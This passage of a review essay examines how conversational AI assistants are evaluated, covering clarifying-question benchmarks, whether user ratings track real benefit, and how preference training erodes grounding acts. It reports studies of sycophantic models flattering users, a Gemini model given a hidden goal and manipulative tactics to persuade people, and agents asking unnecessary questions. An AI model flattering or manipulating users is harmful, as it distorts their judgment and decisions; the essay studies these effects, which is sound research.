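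An assistant that never asks anything gets every task in the last category right and every other task wrong, which gives it 139 out of 578 on the test set, or 24%. GPT-4o got seven more tasks right, for a score of 25.3%. The reasoning model o3-mini asked more often but had the same total, because it lost about as many points by asking unnecessarily as it gained by asking when it should. The overall scores therefore show little more than that these models almost never asked.

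Other fixed habits do better:

| What the assistant does | Score on the test set |
|---|---|
| Never asks | 24% |
| Always follows up | 26% |
| Picks one of the three expected acts at random | 33% |
| Always asks for clarification | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with forecaster-guided instructions | 54% |

An assistant that answered "What do you mean?" to everything would score 50%, twice as high as GPT-4o, because two of the four categories call for asking for clarification. Scores for each category would reveal this habit, which a single overall score hides, because the assistant would get zero for the slogans and the blog name.

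### The forecaster-guided prompt

The last row of the table shows the remedy that Shaikh and colleagues propose. The forecaster from the training part runs on each test request. If it predicts an addressing or disambiguating act, Llama 3.1 8B receives an added instruction to ask for clarification. If it predicts an advancing act, the added instruction is to follow up. Otherwise, Llama receives no added instruction. This raised Llama's score from 24% to 54%.

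The improvement depends a good deal on how the researchers chose the tasks. They selected test requests for which one forecaster's predictions were confident and correct, then used another forecaster, trained in the same way on similar data, to determine when Llama should ask. The two were trained on different parts of WildChat, so the second could not have memorised the test requests, but both are still likely to predict well on the same kinds of request. On ordinary requests, the AUC is 0.61, so the instructions to Llama would often be wrong. The score is also only about four points above that of an assistant that always asks for clarification. A fairer test would choose requests at random and have people decide which ones need a question.

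The result shows that Llama can ask when something prompts it to. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, found a similar gap between what ten older models could do and what they usually did. When asked directly, most of the models correctly labelled 60% to 80% of ambiguous factual questions as ambiguous. When answering the same questions, they asked for clarification at most about 5% of the time, and even less often when given relevant Wikipedia passages. However, many of the models also labelled clear questions as ambiguous, so making them ask for clarification whenever they detect ambiguity would make them ask too often.

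Some independent evidence also suggests that the RIFTS categories reflect real differences between requests. In *Generation Space Size*, Yu, Jabbar and colleagues (2025) had five small models write ten answers to each request and measured how widely the answers varied in meaning. For all five models, the answers varied more on average when RIFTS treats the request as needing clarification. The differences were small, so the two kinds of request must overlap considerably on this measure, and several other measures of a model's uncertainty did not separate the two kinds.

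### Do newer assistants ask more?

The models in *Navigating Rifts* are now old, and several later tests suggest that assistants have changed. For *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) used a language model to help write 500 requests that each lacked a crucial piece of information, and had another model score the replies of 25 assistants. Twelve older assistants scored below 10% for asking clarifying questions. GPT-5, its "Thinking" version, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored between 62% and 81%.

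These percentages aren't comparable with RIFTS scores, because many real requests in RIFTS allow a reasonable guess, whereas every request in *HumanAgencyBench* deliberately leaves out something essential. An October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 67% on *HumanAgencyBench*, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the expected move on only 2% to 5% of the RIFTS tasks in each category that called for one. Every *HumanAgencyBench* request lacks something, so the test doesn't penalize an assistant that always asks for more information. The Claude model's score on that test also dropped after almost any addition to the request, such as a word limit.

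*Invisible Failures* offers the closest comparison on real requests. Potts and Sudhof gave 2,000 single-message WildChat requests to newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, and compared the replies with the originals from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. With Sonnet, the share of replies in which the assistant went ahead without needed clarification fell from 39.5% to 21.7%, while the share in which it delivered too much rose from 17.2% to 27.9%. Sonnet seems to have improved on one kind of disambiguating act and become worse on the other. However, Sonnet was one of the three models that labelled the replies, and the fall in missing clarification could mean better guesses instead of more questions.

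AI agents, which carry out longer tasks with tools, differ greatly in how often they ask questions. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. GPT-5.2 also completed fewer tasks than Claude (3% against 11%), but the models differ in too many other ways to attribute this to the questions. *LHAW* (2026) examines whether the questions were necessary. A judging model found unnecessary clarification in 38% of the trials in which GPT-5.2 asked the simulated user something, and too little clarification in 31% of the corresponding trials with Gemini models. RIFTS would be poor at detecting unnecessary questions like GPT-5.2's, because only a quarter of its tasks penalise an assistant for asking at all.

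## Do people prefer the assistants that serve them best?

Chat logs record what users did next, but seldom whether they were better off. Evaluators could ask them, and anyone who relies on votes or satisfaction ratings assumes that users' answers are roughly accurate.

### What users know and what they miss

Like Arena's voters, other users know what they wanted, and they can mark an assistant down for failures that labellers' lists of errors leave out. Anyone who overrules users also has to decide for them what counts as a gain, which is easy for an arithmetic problem but hard for advice about a quarrel with a sister.

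Users can sometimes tell a charming assistant from a useful one. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which 2,028 British adults talked to a version of Llama 3.1 70B for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal calculations to make some versions warm and personal and others cold and formal. On 100-point scales, people rated the warm versions 7.4 points more engaging and 5.4 points more likeable than the cold ones, but no more helpful (a difference of 0.2, with a margin of error from −1.9 to 2.3). Four weeks of use had no discernible benefit for psychosocial health, so the helpfulness ratings matched that outcome better than the engagement ratings did. The match is loose, however, because some participants spent the month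 discussing British politics and probably weren't thinking about their health when they rated helpfulness.

The main argument against trusting users is that they often ask because they lack the knowledge to check the answer. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of everyday medical problems and asked what kind of care each problem needed and which conditions might be responsible. Three randomly assigned groups used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and health websites.

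The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when they worked alone from the full descriptions. People using the models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high in the control group, which had no model. People identified the right kind of care about 43% of the time, with no significant difference between the two groups.

Part of the problem was that users left out symptoms. But the models mentioned a relevant condition in about two thirds to three quarters of the conversations, and many users failed to pick it out. Only 34% of the conditions the models suggested were correct, compared with 39% of those users finally listed, so users chose hardly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. One user explained a decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

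People who can't tell good suggestions from bad ones are poorly placed to judge the assistant that made them. Bean and colleagues asked participants how much they trusted the models and whether they would recommend them, but the main analysis didn't compare these answers with accuracy, so the trial shows only why ratings might mislead. HALIE's crossword study comes closer to showing that they do, because the model players found most helpful did not reliably improve their answers.

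### Higher ratings, worse outcomes

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them too much, and it led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in 2025. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested its effects in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being someone, such as one side in a household dispute, whom members of an online forum had judged to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of that person's actions. In the other experiment, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The model was instructed to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, a preprint of the same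 title).

The table gives the estimated effect of approval compared with disapproval, in points on seven-point scales.

| Experiment | Rated quality of the replies | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, tone varied (804 people) | +0.64 | +2.07 | −1.34 (28% lower) |
| Imagined conflict, stated author varied (801) | +0.90 | +1.55 | −1.04 (21% lower) |
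| Own conflict, live chat (800) | +0.46 | +1.03 | −0.49 (10% lower) |

Participants who read approving replies liked them better and were more inclined to use the assistant again, but they were less willing to apologise or make amends. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one. Participants didn't seem to notice the flattery. According to the preprint, they called the approving assistant "objective" or "fair" about as often as the disapproving one.

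In the experiment that varied the stated author, people rated the same text 0.64 points higher in quality when they thought a human had written it, but that belief did not measurably increase the text's effect on their judgment.

These results are strong evidence that ratings can reward advice that makes people less likely to mend a quarrel. They are weaker evidence about votes, because each participant saw replies from only one kind of assistant, and someone who saw both replies side by side might realise that one was flattery. Cheng and colleagues also acknowledge that they had no neutral assistant, though they found that people tended to take neutral replies as approval. Without a neutral group, the experiments can't show how much of the gap comes from flattery making people less willing to mend the quarrel and how much from criticism making them more willing.

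Whether the outcome was worse also depends on who was at fault. The forum had judged the imagined conflicts, but nobody had judged the real ones, which the researchers had chosen for their ambiguity. Some participants in the real conflicts may have been right not to apologise. The case for trusting users is strongest here, because it was the researchers who decided that "willingness to repair" was a good result.

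The experiments measured intentions, which people may not act on. But *Tailored to you* (2026) cites one study in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations, and another in which repeated exposure to sycophantic advice affected how satisfied people were with their social lives.

Ratings can also fail to reflect differences in behaviour. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), lay people judged emotional support from a model responding in its default style, as a friend and as a therapist. The three styles differed substantially in how often the model endorsed what the user had said or offered another perspective, but their average helpfulness scores were almost the same (2.73, 2.87 and 2.78). If endorsement affects people as much as Cheng and colleagues found, a developer who relied on these scores would miss an important difference.

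### Preferences that change with use

The answer also depends on when an evaluator asks. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the warm versions were 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session but only 4 points more by the twentieth. People tired of the warmth and got used to the formality. A vote after one conversation, which is roughly what Arena collects, would have shown almost three times the lasting advantage.

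Users grew more attached to the warm versions even as their appeal faded. They reported an average of 6 points more sadness when conversations ended, and the difference widened over the month. They also became more interested in AI companionship. A wish to come back is therefore ambiguous evidence, because the assistant may have helped or the user may have formed a habit.

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a 28-day trial, run with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned participants to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice. Before and after the trial, participants answered separately whether they would choose to talk about personal issues with an AI and whether they would choose to do so with a human, so they could say yes to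 both.

| Topic of the daily conversations | Would choose AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Free choice | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Impersonal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |
| Everyone | 25.4% → 31.9% | 82.1% → 76.5% |

An evaluator would have found more support for AI among these people on the last day than on the first, partly because they had been using it. This comparison needs some caution because the groups in the table differed at the start, even though they were assigned at random: 31.6% of the personal group already favoured AI, against 20.2% of the impersonal group. Only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled were in the final sample, and those who disliked personal talks with an AI may have been more likely to drop out of the group that required them. Shi and colleagues adjusted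 for starting preferences, which corrects for some of this problem but perhaps not all of it.

The trial doesn't show whether the change was good for anyone, because it measured stated preferences, not whom people turned to or how they felt. Shi and colleagues leave the effects on well-being to future work. A new willingness to confide in a chatbot may help someone who has no one to talk to, but it may harm someone who stops calling a friend as a result.

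In two shorter experiments, Shi and colleagues asked people whether they would rather share an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then randomly assigned them to talk to one or the other for five minutes. The AI got clearly better ratings than the human only from people who had asked for an AI. But a language model that scored the AI's replies for empathy found no difference between replies to people who had wanted an AI and replies to those who hadn't. High satisfaction among people who chose a product may therefore be a poor guide to how others would rate it.

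### When good advice is unwelcome

Users' habits and expectations can also work against accurate advice. In *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (Raghunath, Thies and Jain, 2026), 100 people on a campus in Bangalore compared transcripts from two chatbots that asked similar questions and reached the same diagnosis. One chatbot then followed clinical guidelines. For a cold, for example, it recommended rest, and paracetamol if the fever rose. The other prescribed what many Indian doctors do, such as antibiotics for a cold.

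Across three medical problems, 54 of 100 participants mostly chose the chatbot that overprescribed. That is statistically indistinguishable from an even split, although the abstract describes it as a majority rejecting the guidelines. The evidence for a difference by education is much stronger: 64% of participants with a degree preferred the chatbot that followed the guidelines, compared with 28% of those with no education beyond school. Some participants called the overprescribing chatbot smarter or more empathetic, although the two chatbots differed only in what they prescribed.

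A second group of 100 compared the overprescribing chatbot with one that gave the guideline advice plus a short explanation, such as that antibiotics treat bacterial infections and not the common cold. This time 85% chose the guideline advice. One participant liked that the answers "can be cross-checked".

The explanation probably gave people something to reason with, but it may also have persuaded them just by sounding knowledgeable. Raghunath and colleagues could have tested this by attaching an equally fluent explanation to the antibiotics. If that had persuaded people just as well, explanations would make people's votes easier to sway without making them more accurate. The study also used imagined illnesses and treated the guidelines as the standard for a good answer, so it didn't measure anyone's health.

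### A chatbot that people liked and that helped

Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné (2026), in *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?*, found higher ratings together with a better outcome. Their chatbot, overit, has one conversation of about 20 minutes with each person. It asks about the breakup, looks for a painful belief such as "I'm not good enough", questions the evidence for it and suggests other explanations. Of 254 adults in the United States and Britain, about half, chosen at random, used the chatbot, and the rest only filled in surveys in the same app.

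After a week, scores on a 16-question scale of distress had fallen by 9.2 points among people who had used the chatbot and 3.7 points among those who hadn't, a difference of 0.70 standard deviations. After about a month, scores had fallen by 9.8 and 7.3 points, and the difference had shrunk to 0.26 standard deviations. The chatbot may have sped up people's recovery more than it changed how much they eventually recovered. Its users were also more willing to recommend the app (7.9 out of 10 against 5.8) and rated it more supportive.

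This agreement is between group averages, so it doesn't establish that the people who liked the chatbot most recovered most. The chatbot's ratings were also compared with those of a weak alternative, an app that offered the control group a questionnaire. A third of participants were missing from the one-week survey, and both distress and ratings were self-reported.

The breakup trial shows that people can like an assistant that helps them, but it provides little evidence about whether they will like one that finds fault with them. Menzel and colleagues designed overit to resist the tendency to agree with users, but many of the beliefs it challenged were painful ones that users held about themselves. One participant realised that they had been "carrying the blame" when someone they trusted had failed them, a realisation that may be as pleasant as flattery. The critical assistant in the sycophancy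 experiments, by contrast, told people that they had behaved badly.

### When a vote is informative

These studies suggest that a preference is a good guide to benefit under three conditions:

- the user can check the answer;
- the effect shows before the user votes;
- the cost of a bad answer falls on the user.

Each condition removes a different source of error. A user who can't check an answer has to judge it by how it sounds. A user who votes before the answer has had its effect can only predict that effect. A user who isn't harmed by a bad answer has little reason to mark it down, even after noticing the problem. Advice to take unnecessary antibiotics is an example of this last case, because overuse breeds resistant bacteria that endanger other patients.

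| Study and outcome | Can the user check? | Does the effect show in time? | Who bears the cost? | Did preference match the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menzel and colleagues: breakup distress | Yes, it is their own feeling | Partly, within a week | The user | Yes, on average |
| Kirk and colleagues: psychosocial health | Partly | No | Mostly the user | Helpfulness yes, engagement no |
| Raghunath and colleagues: advice in line with guidelines | Rarely without an explanation | No | The user and other patients | Depended on education and explanation |
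| Cheng and colleagues: repairing a conflict | Hardly | No | The user and the other person | No |
| Bean and colleagues: medical decisions | Hardly | No | Mostly the user | Not compared |

The five studies fit this explanation, but they can't prove it because they differ in topic, country and model. A better test would change one condition at a time, for instance by giving half of the voters a reliable way to check the answers and seeing whether their votes moved towards the accurate ones.

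The conditions are easier to meet for parts of a task than for a whole task. The nurse can check the dates, employers and licences on a finished resume in a few minutes, and would suffer the consequences of a mistake in them. If the nurse has read the page carefully, a vote is good evidence about those details. But users do not always read carefully. In the clarifying-question experiment, users who were more satisfied also accepted more faulty answers.

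The nurse can't check how well the resume appeals to a school before voting. A recruiter could judge that better, and the number of interviews it leads to would be a better measure still. An invented certificate fails the condition about effects on other people, because it might get the nurse the job while putting the school and its pupils at risk. The nurse's approval wouldn't excuse an assistant that wrote it. An evaluator could therefore ask the nurse about accuracy and tone, ask a recruiter about fit, and ignore the early vote on the first reply.

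### Measuring outcomes directly

If preferences are informative only under such conditions, evaluators could give them less weight and measure outcomes in randomised trials. Bean and colleagues recommend testing medical assistants with real users before any public release. Cheng and colleagues want developers to aim for long-term social outcomes as well as immediate satisfaction.

The best argument for trials is that they have a control group. A control group can show, for example, that people with a search engine identify a relevant condition more often than users of a medical assistant, who do so a third of the time. Ratings by the assistant's own users could not reveal this, and without the comparison the assistant might seem modestly useful.

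Bean and colleagues also tried cheaper substitutes for testing with real people, but these did not predict how well people did. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on exam questions about a condition while people using that model scored below 20% on the matching problem. Simulated patients, played by GPT-4o, named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but their success on a given problem was unrelated to how well real people did.

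Trials also have weaknesses, one of which is that researchers have to choose which outcome matters, such as apologising, following a guideline or feeling less distress, and users may disagree. One participant in Bangalore, given advice that meant two days away from the office, said there were "other pressures". A trial that scores only agreement with guidelines would count acting on those pressures as a mistake. Researchers can reduce the problem by asking participants beforehand what they want from the conversation and measuring that too.

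The trials also cover few models and short periods. Bean and colleagues tested three models, and Menzel and colleagues tested one product. None of the trials with repeated conversations lasted longer than four weeks, so they can't show what happens to someone who confides in a chatbot for years.

They are also slow, so a trial of one product can describe an assistant that people no longer use. Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024 and published in February 2026, by which time developers had replaced all three models with newer ones. A newer model might give better advice, although it would still depend on users to mention the right symptoms. Assistants also change in how they relate to users. Kirk and colleagues had a language model score 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 on how much they sought a relationship with the user, and the scores rose by almost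 a point a year on a ten-point scale.

Kirk and colleagues partly avoided this problem by testing different levels of warmth instead of a particular product. They could then place other models on the same scale, which ran from −1 to +1, and found that the typical 2025 model was moderately warm, at 0.28. Appeal and attachment also peaked at moderate warmth in their trial. Results about a behaviour can stay useful after the tested model is no longer in use, provided that the behaviour has the same effect in a more capable assistant.

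## Does making the right conversational move help the user?

Counts of dialogue acts, like votes, need to be checked against whether the user benefited. A reader of a transcript may approve when an assistant asks a sensible question or shows sympathy, but the move helps the user only if the conversation turns out better than it would have without it.

### Why chat logs cannot settle it

If an evaluator takes a large collection of chats and compares those in which the assistant asked a clarifying question with those in which it didn't, helpful questions can look harmful. Suppose an assistant receives 100 vague requests and 100 clear ones. Asking a question raises the success rate on vague requests from 40% to 60% and leaves the rate on clear ones at 90%. The assistant asks about 60 of the vague requests and 10 of the clear ones. Conversations with a question then succeed 64% of the time (45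 of 70), and those without one succeed 75% of the time (97 of 130).

A researcher who knew which requests were vague could compare vague requests only with each other, but a log doesn't record what the user had in mind. The comparison can also be biased in favor of asking questions. People who answer an assistant's questions are probably more patient than those who don't, and may get better results for that reason.

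Deciding at random whether the assistant asks a question deals with both problems, because vague requests and patient users then occur about equally often with and without a question. The comparison has to include people who ignored the question or left when they saw it, since excluding them would bring back the bias towards patient users. It is also hard to change only one act, because a question makes the conversation longer, gives the user time to think and brings in information that changes the answer. Most of the experiments below changed something else as well.

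### Evidence that questions improve results

Tix (2024), in *Follow-Up Questions Improve Documents Generated by Large Language Models*, studied a task much like the nurse's. Sixty-five people asked for short documents, such as letters and emails, and answered three questions from a model. They then saw two documents side by side, one written from the request and their answers and the other from the request alone. Across 71 such pairs, they preferred the document based on their answers 41 times and the other one 25 times.

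In 36 cases, people went on to revise one or both documents. They then preferred the question-based document in 18 cases and the other in 13, a difference that is no longer statistically significant. This is partly because there were fewer cases, since the share choosing the question-based document, among people with a preference, only fell from 62% to 58%. But they split 13 to 12 on which document was more useful, so revision may have made the other document about as useful, as the nurse's corrections might do for Assistant A's resume.

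Tix also gave the model different instructions for the two documents. It asked for "creative original insights" only in the question-based version, which may explain some of that version's appeal. People abandoned 14 of the 89 requests they began, perhaps sometimes because they disliked the questions.

In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025), 130 people discussed a health question of their own with two assistants, in random order. One was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the other was a version the researchers had trained to ask about the user's situation. The trained version asked a clarifying question in 88% of its first replies, and the ordinary one in 8%. People found the trained version more helpful and better tailored to their circumstances. But they didn't clearly favor either assistant when asked which they would use next time or which had done more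 to help them reach their goal.

The trained version also showed its current answer in a separate column, so the layout may account for some of the difference. Sayres and colleagues didn't check whether people ended up with more accurate beliefs or better health, and satisfaction is weak evidence of either.

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* measured success directly, though with AI agents and no human users. The researchers removed an important detail from an agent's instructions and supplied it later, in a message worded as if the user had forgotten to mention it. In one set of tasks that required software tools, agents that never learned the missing goal succeeded on 40% of tasks at least once in three attempts. Agents that learned it a tenth of the way through succeeded on 78%, almost as high as the 80% with complete instructions.

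Missing information can therefore matter a lot. But the agents in this test didn't have to ask for it, and the answer was always correct, so 78% is closer to the result of a perfect question than of a typical one. Real users sometimes give wrong answers. In *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (2020), 12% to 17% of people's answers to questions about a product they were looking for contradicted the product's description.

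### What users do after answering

A better answer helps less if the user stops checking it. Zheng and colleagues tested this and found that people who had answered clarifying questions accepted more faulty answers. The researchers wrote six scenarios about everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment or arranging a group dinner, and gave each of 180 participants three. Half got an answer straight away, and the other half answered two questions first.

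Each decision had three parts, and each part combined a fixed requirement with a choice left to the participant. In one case, participants had to buy a smart lock and have it working within a week. The assistant might ask whether they wanted to install the lock themselves or pay someone to do it. A faulty answer would match that choice but break the requirement, for example by recommending self-installation with a bracket that takes two weeks to arrive. The requirements stayed on the screen next to the answer, so participants could find the error by comparing the two.

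Each participant saw three answers. One met every requirement, and the other two each contained one planted error. Participants could accept an answer unchanged, or mark the parts they wanted changed and write a request.

| Measure | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reviewing an answer | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| All answers accepted unchanged | 46% | 60% |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
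| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Faulty answers whose error the participant pointed out | 38% | 30% |
| Feeling that the assistant understood what mattered (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Satisfaction (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |

All of these differences are statistically significant except the one for pointing out errors. The reported averages and standard deviations imply a 95% interval of roughly 12 to 40 seconds for the reduction in reviewing time and 4 to 24 percentage points for the rise in overall acceptance. The effect is probably real, but these intervals are wide enough that its size is quite uncertain.

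Questions made people more willing to accept both correct and faulty answers. The gap between the two acceptance rates was 22 points without questions and 24 points with them, so people who had answered questions were about as good at telling correct answers from faulty ones as people who hadn't. Some of the increase in acceptance is a benefit, because the answers also suited people better. Requests for changes based on personal taste fell from 19% of answers to 11%.

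Among participants who had answered questions, 60% accepted the answer when the error was in a part that a question had addressed, compared with 43% when it was in the remaining part. They also pointed out fewer of the errors in the parts that a question had addressed (23%, compared with 37%). The 43% acceptance rate is close to the 39% for people who had answered no questions, which suggests that most of the extra acceptance of errors among participants who had answered questions concerned the topics they had discussed with the assistant.

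Zheng and colleagues offer two explanations. One comes from the theory of grounding, in which people stop checking once they seem to understand each other well enough. A user who has decided who will install the lock may feel that everything about the installation is settled, including the delivery date. The other is that people read a paragraph less critically when it matches the choice they have just made. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because a computer picked the preferences at random when the assistant hadn't asked for them. Participants who answered questions therefore got both the exchange and a more personal answer. A third group that stated its preferences without being asked would help to show whether the exchange or the more personal answer mattered.

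The planted errors were also unusually common, appearing in two of every three answers. This may have made some participants suspicious, and people who seldom meet an error might check even less. The decisions were imaginary, so participants did not face the consequences of a bad choice, such as a lock arriving late. The results also may not apply to factual errors, which are harder to spot. In a pilot with 21 people, six found a broken requirement and only one found a factual error, so the main study used broken requirements.

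### Fewer errors, weaker checking

The experiment doesn't show whether clarifying questions leave users with more errors overall. The researchers prepared the answers in advance and fixed the number of errors, so the questions could not prevent any. In practice, an assistant that asks questions might make fewer errors while its users miss more of them.

Suppose that 40 of every 100 answers are faulty when the assistant asks nothing, and that users accept faulty answers at the rates in the experiment.

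| Situation | Faulty answers per 100 | Share accepted | Faulty answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 40 | 39% | about 16 |
| Questions prevent a tenth of the errors | 36 | 52% | about 19 |
| Questions prevent a quarter of the errors | 30 | 52% | about 16 |
| Questions prevent half of the errors | 20 | 52% | about 10 |

The questions have to prevent a quarter of the errors to break even. If all the remaining errors were in parts that the assistant had asked about, where users accepted 60% of faulty answers, they would have to prevent 35%. These thresholds don't depend on the 40 in the example, but they assume that acceptance rates stay the same as errors become rarer.

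Whether a question can prevent that many errors depends on the kind of error. Asking the nurse which job the resume is for can prevent a resume for the wrong job, but not a misspelled name. The errors in the experiment were more like misspellings. The one-week deadline was already in the request, and asking who should install the lock wouldn't stop an assistant from overlooking the deadline. When errors are of this kind, asking questions could easily leave users worse off. Zheng and colleagues suggest that assistants could run extra checks on the parts of an answer they asked the user about, but haven't tested this.

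### Empathy and manipulation

Researchers have also varied acts other than questions. Li, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change*, built three versions of a chatbot that coaches people to exercise. They instructed the first not to show empathy and let the second respond as the model normally would. The third had an added component that checked for remarks such as "I could have done better" and gave the chatbot guidance on how a health professional might respond. Participants switched versions every week for six weeks, so those who finished used each version twice.

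| Version | Average reported steps | Intention to follow the advice (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| No empathy | 4,741 | 4.36 |
| Usual manner | 5,217 | 4.33 |
| Added empathy | 4,885 | 4.23 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. People's intention to follow the advice did improve faster with the added-empathy version than with the no-empathy version, but by less than a tenth of a point per week. Li and colleagues conclude that empathy helps even when users don't notice it. Their evidence is weak, because the main analysis covers only 13 of the 33 people who started, and participants reported their own steps.

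Participants walked more as the study went on, whichever version they used. Everyone had a coach, so the study can't show whether coaching caused the increase. One participant felt "pressured to do something" because the chatbot would ask about it again, which suggests regular check-ins may have mattered more than sympathy. A language model that scored the conversations gave the no-empathy version clearly lower scores for empathy. An evaluator who relied on those scores would have seen a large difference between the versions, even though their effects on exercise didn't detectably differ.

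A much larger study found a similar mismatch for manipulation. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) recruited 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India for experiments on public policy, investments and food supplements. Some participants read cards that argued for one side, while others talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of persuading them. The researchers told one version to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, and gave the other only the goal. They measured whether participants' opinions had grown stronger or reversed, and whether participants would act on those opinions, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus payment.

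The researchers counted manipulative tactics only in the policy conversations. The model used at least one in 30.3% of replies when it was instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it was given only the goal. Both versions changed people's opinions more than the cards did, but they did not differ significantly from each other on any of the four measures. In each of the other two subjects, the version instructed to manipulate did have a larger effect on one measure. It strengthened more opinions about investments and reversed more opinions about supplements.

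People were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in those where it disparaged another group or encouraged distrust of their surroundings. These associations have the same weakness as those in chat logs. The model may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting, so these appeals would appear to backfire even if they had no effect.

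The number of manipulative tactics was therefore a poor guide to how much people changed their minds. Akbulut and colleagues still argue for counting them, because an attempt to bypass someone's judgment wrongs that person even if it fails. This is a good reason to count some acts, but it doesn't apply to clarifying questions, which are worth asking only if they lead to something useful.

### Timing, quality and the user's response

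The value of a clarifying question depends on when the assistant asks it, how good it is and what the user does next.

The agent experiment shows how much timing can matter. When the missing detail was the goal of the task, supplying it early nearly doubled the success rate, but the benefit soon disappeared:

| When the agent learned the detail | Success, goal missing | Success, data source missing |
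|---|---|---|
| Never | 40% | 33% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% |

Late information about the data source may even have done harm, perhaps because the agent had to reconcile it with work it had already done. But in a set of programming tasks, learning a missing rule 90% of the way through still raised success from 56% to 68%. The results of *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* therefore don't support its summary's claim that any clarification after the halfway point is worse than none. The task sets were small, so the exact percentages matter less than the early drop for goals.

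When agents were free to ask, they tended to ask late. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked its first halfway through. An evaluator who only counted questions would give these the same credit as questions asked at the start. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) describes a system designed to address this problem. One model writes a possible question and a possible answer, and a separate component decides which to send.

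In web search, the effect of a clarifying question depends on its quality. In *Asking Clarifying Questions* (Zou, Sun and colleagues), 89 people searched for information on set topics, such as a holiday in Bellevue, Washington. For that topic, a good question was "Which Bellevue are you interested in?", and a poor one asked what they wanted to know about Bellevue Hospital in New York. Poor questions lowered search performance and satisfaction, although a good question afterwards partly reversed this. People did better, and with less effort, when the system showed only the good questions.

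An earlier experiment on search, *Users Meet Clarifying Questions* (Zou, Aliannejadi and colleagues, 2023), found that even questions of middling quality did harm. The findings may not carry over fully to chat, because search engines show results alongside their questions, so people can continue without answering. But *Asking What Matters* (2026) also found that asking more questions did not consistently improve success when AI worked on software tasks. As the number of questions rose, users could answer a smaller share of them.

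A good question at the right time achieves little if the user doesn't respond to it. Before their larger experiment, Sayres and colleagues tested early versions of their health assistant in interviews. When one version asked questions for several turns before answering, all ten participants answered at least one, and eight preferred this version to one that answered immediately. A later version scattered questions through long answers, and only one participant in ten answered them directly. Some people overlooked the questions, and one took them for "rhetorical questions to consider".

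## What happens when a vote or an act count becomes the training target

Developers can tolerate some error in votes or act counts when they use them to compare finished assistants. Training on these measures is riskier because the model learns whatever raises the score, whether or not it helps the user.

In preference optimisation, developers collect pairs of replies to the same message, one preferred and one rejected, and train the assistant to be more likely to write replies like the preferred ones. Some methods use a reward model, while direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the assistant directly on the pairs.

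For each pair, DPO tries to increase

log σ( β × [ log(P(preferred) / P₀(preferred)) − log(P(rejected) / P₀(rejected)) ] ).

Here P is the probability the model now gives to a reply, and P₀ is the probability it gave before this training. The constant β controls how far the model moves from its starting point, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The formula uses only each reply's probabilities and which reply won. If someone prefers Assistant A's page to Assistant B's two questions, DPO makes such questions less likely, however good B's resume would have been.

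### Preference training and grounding acts

In *Grounding Gaps*, Shaikh and colleagues looked for this effect by training Mistral 7B, a small open model, in two stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate example conversations. In the second, they applied DPO using UltraFeedback, a collection of preferences. They saved ten versions of the model in each stage and had each one write the next message in the emotional-support conversations. They then used kappa to measure whether each version's grounding acts fell in the same places as the human supporters'.

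Supervised fine-tuning had no consistent effect on agreement. During DPO, agreement fell as training progressed, with correlations between training progress and agreement of -0.70 for follow-ups, -0.78 for clarifications and -0.89 for acknowledgments. These correlations show how steadily agreement fell, not how far. All ten versions came from a single training run, so another run might have produced different results.

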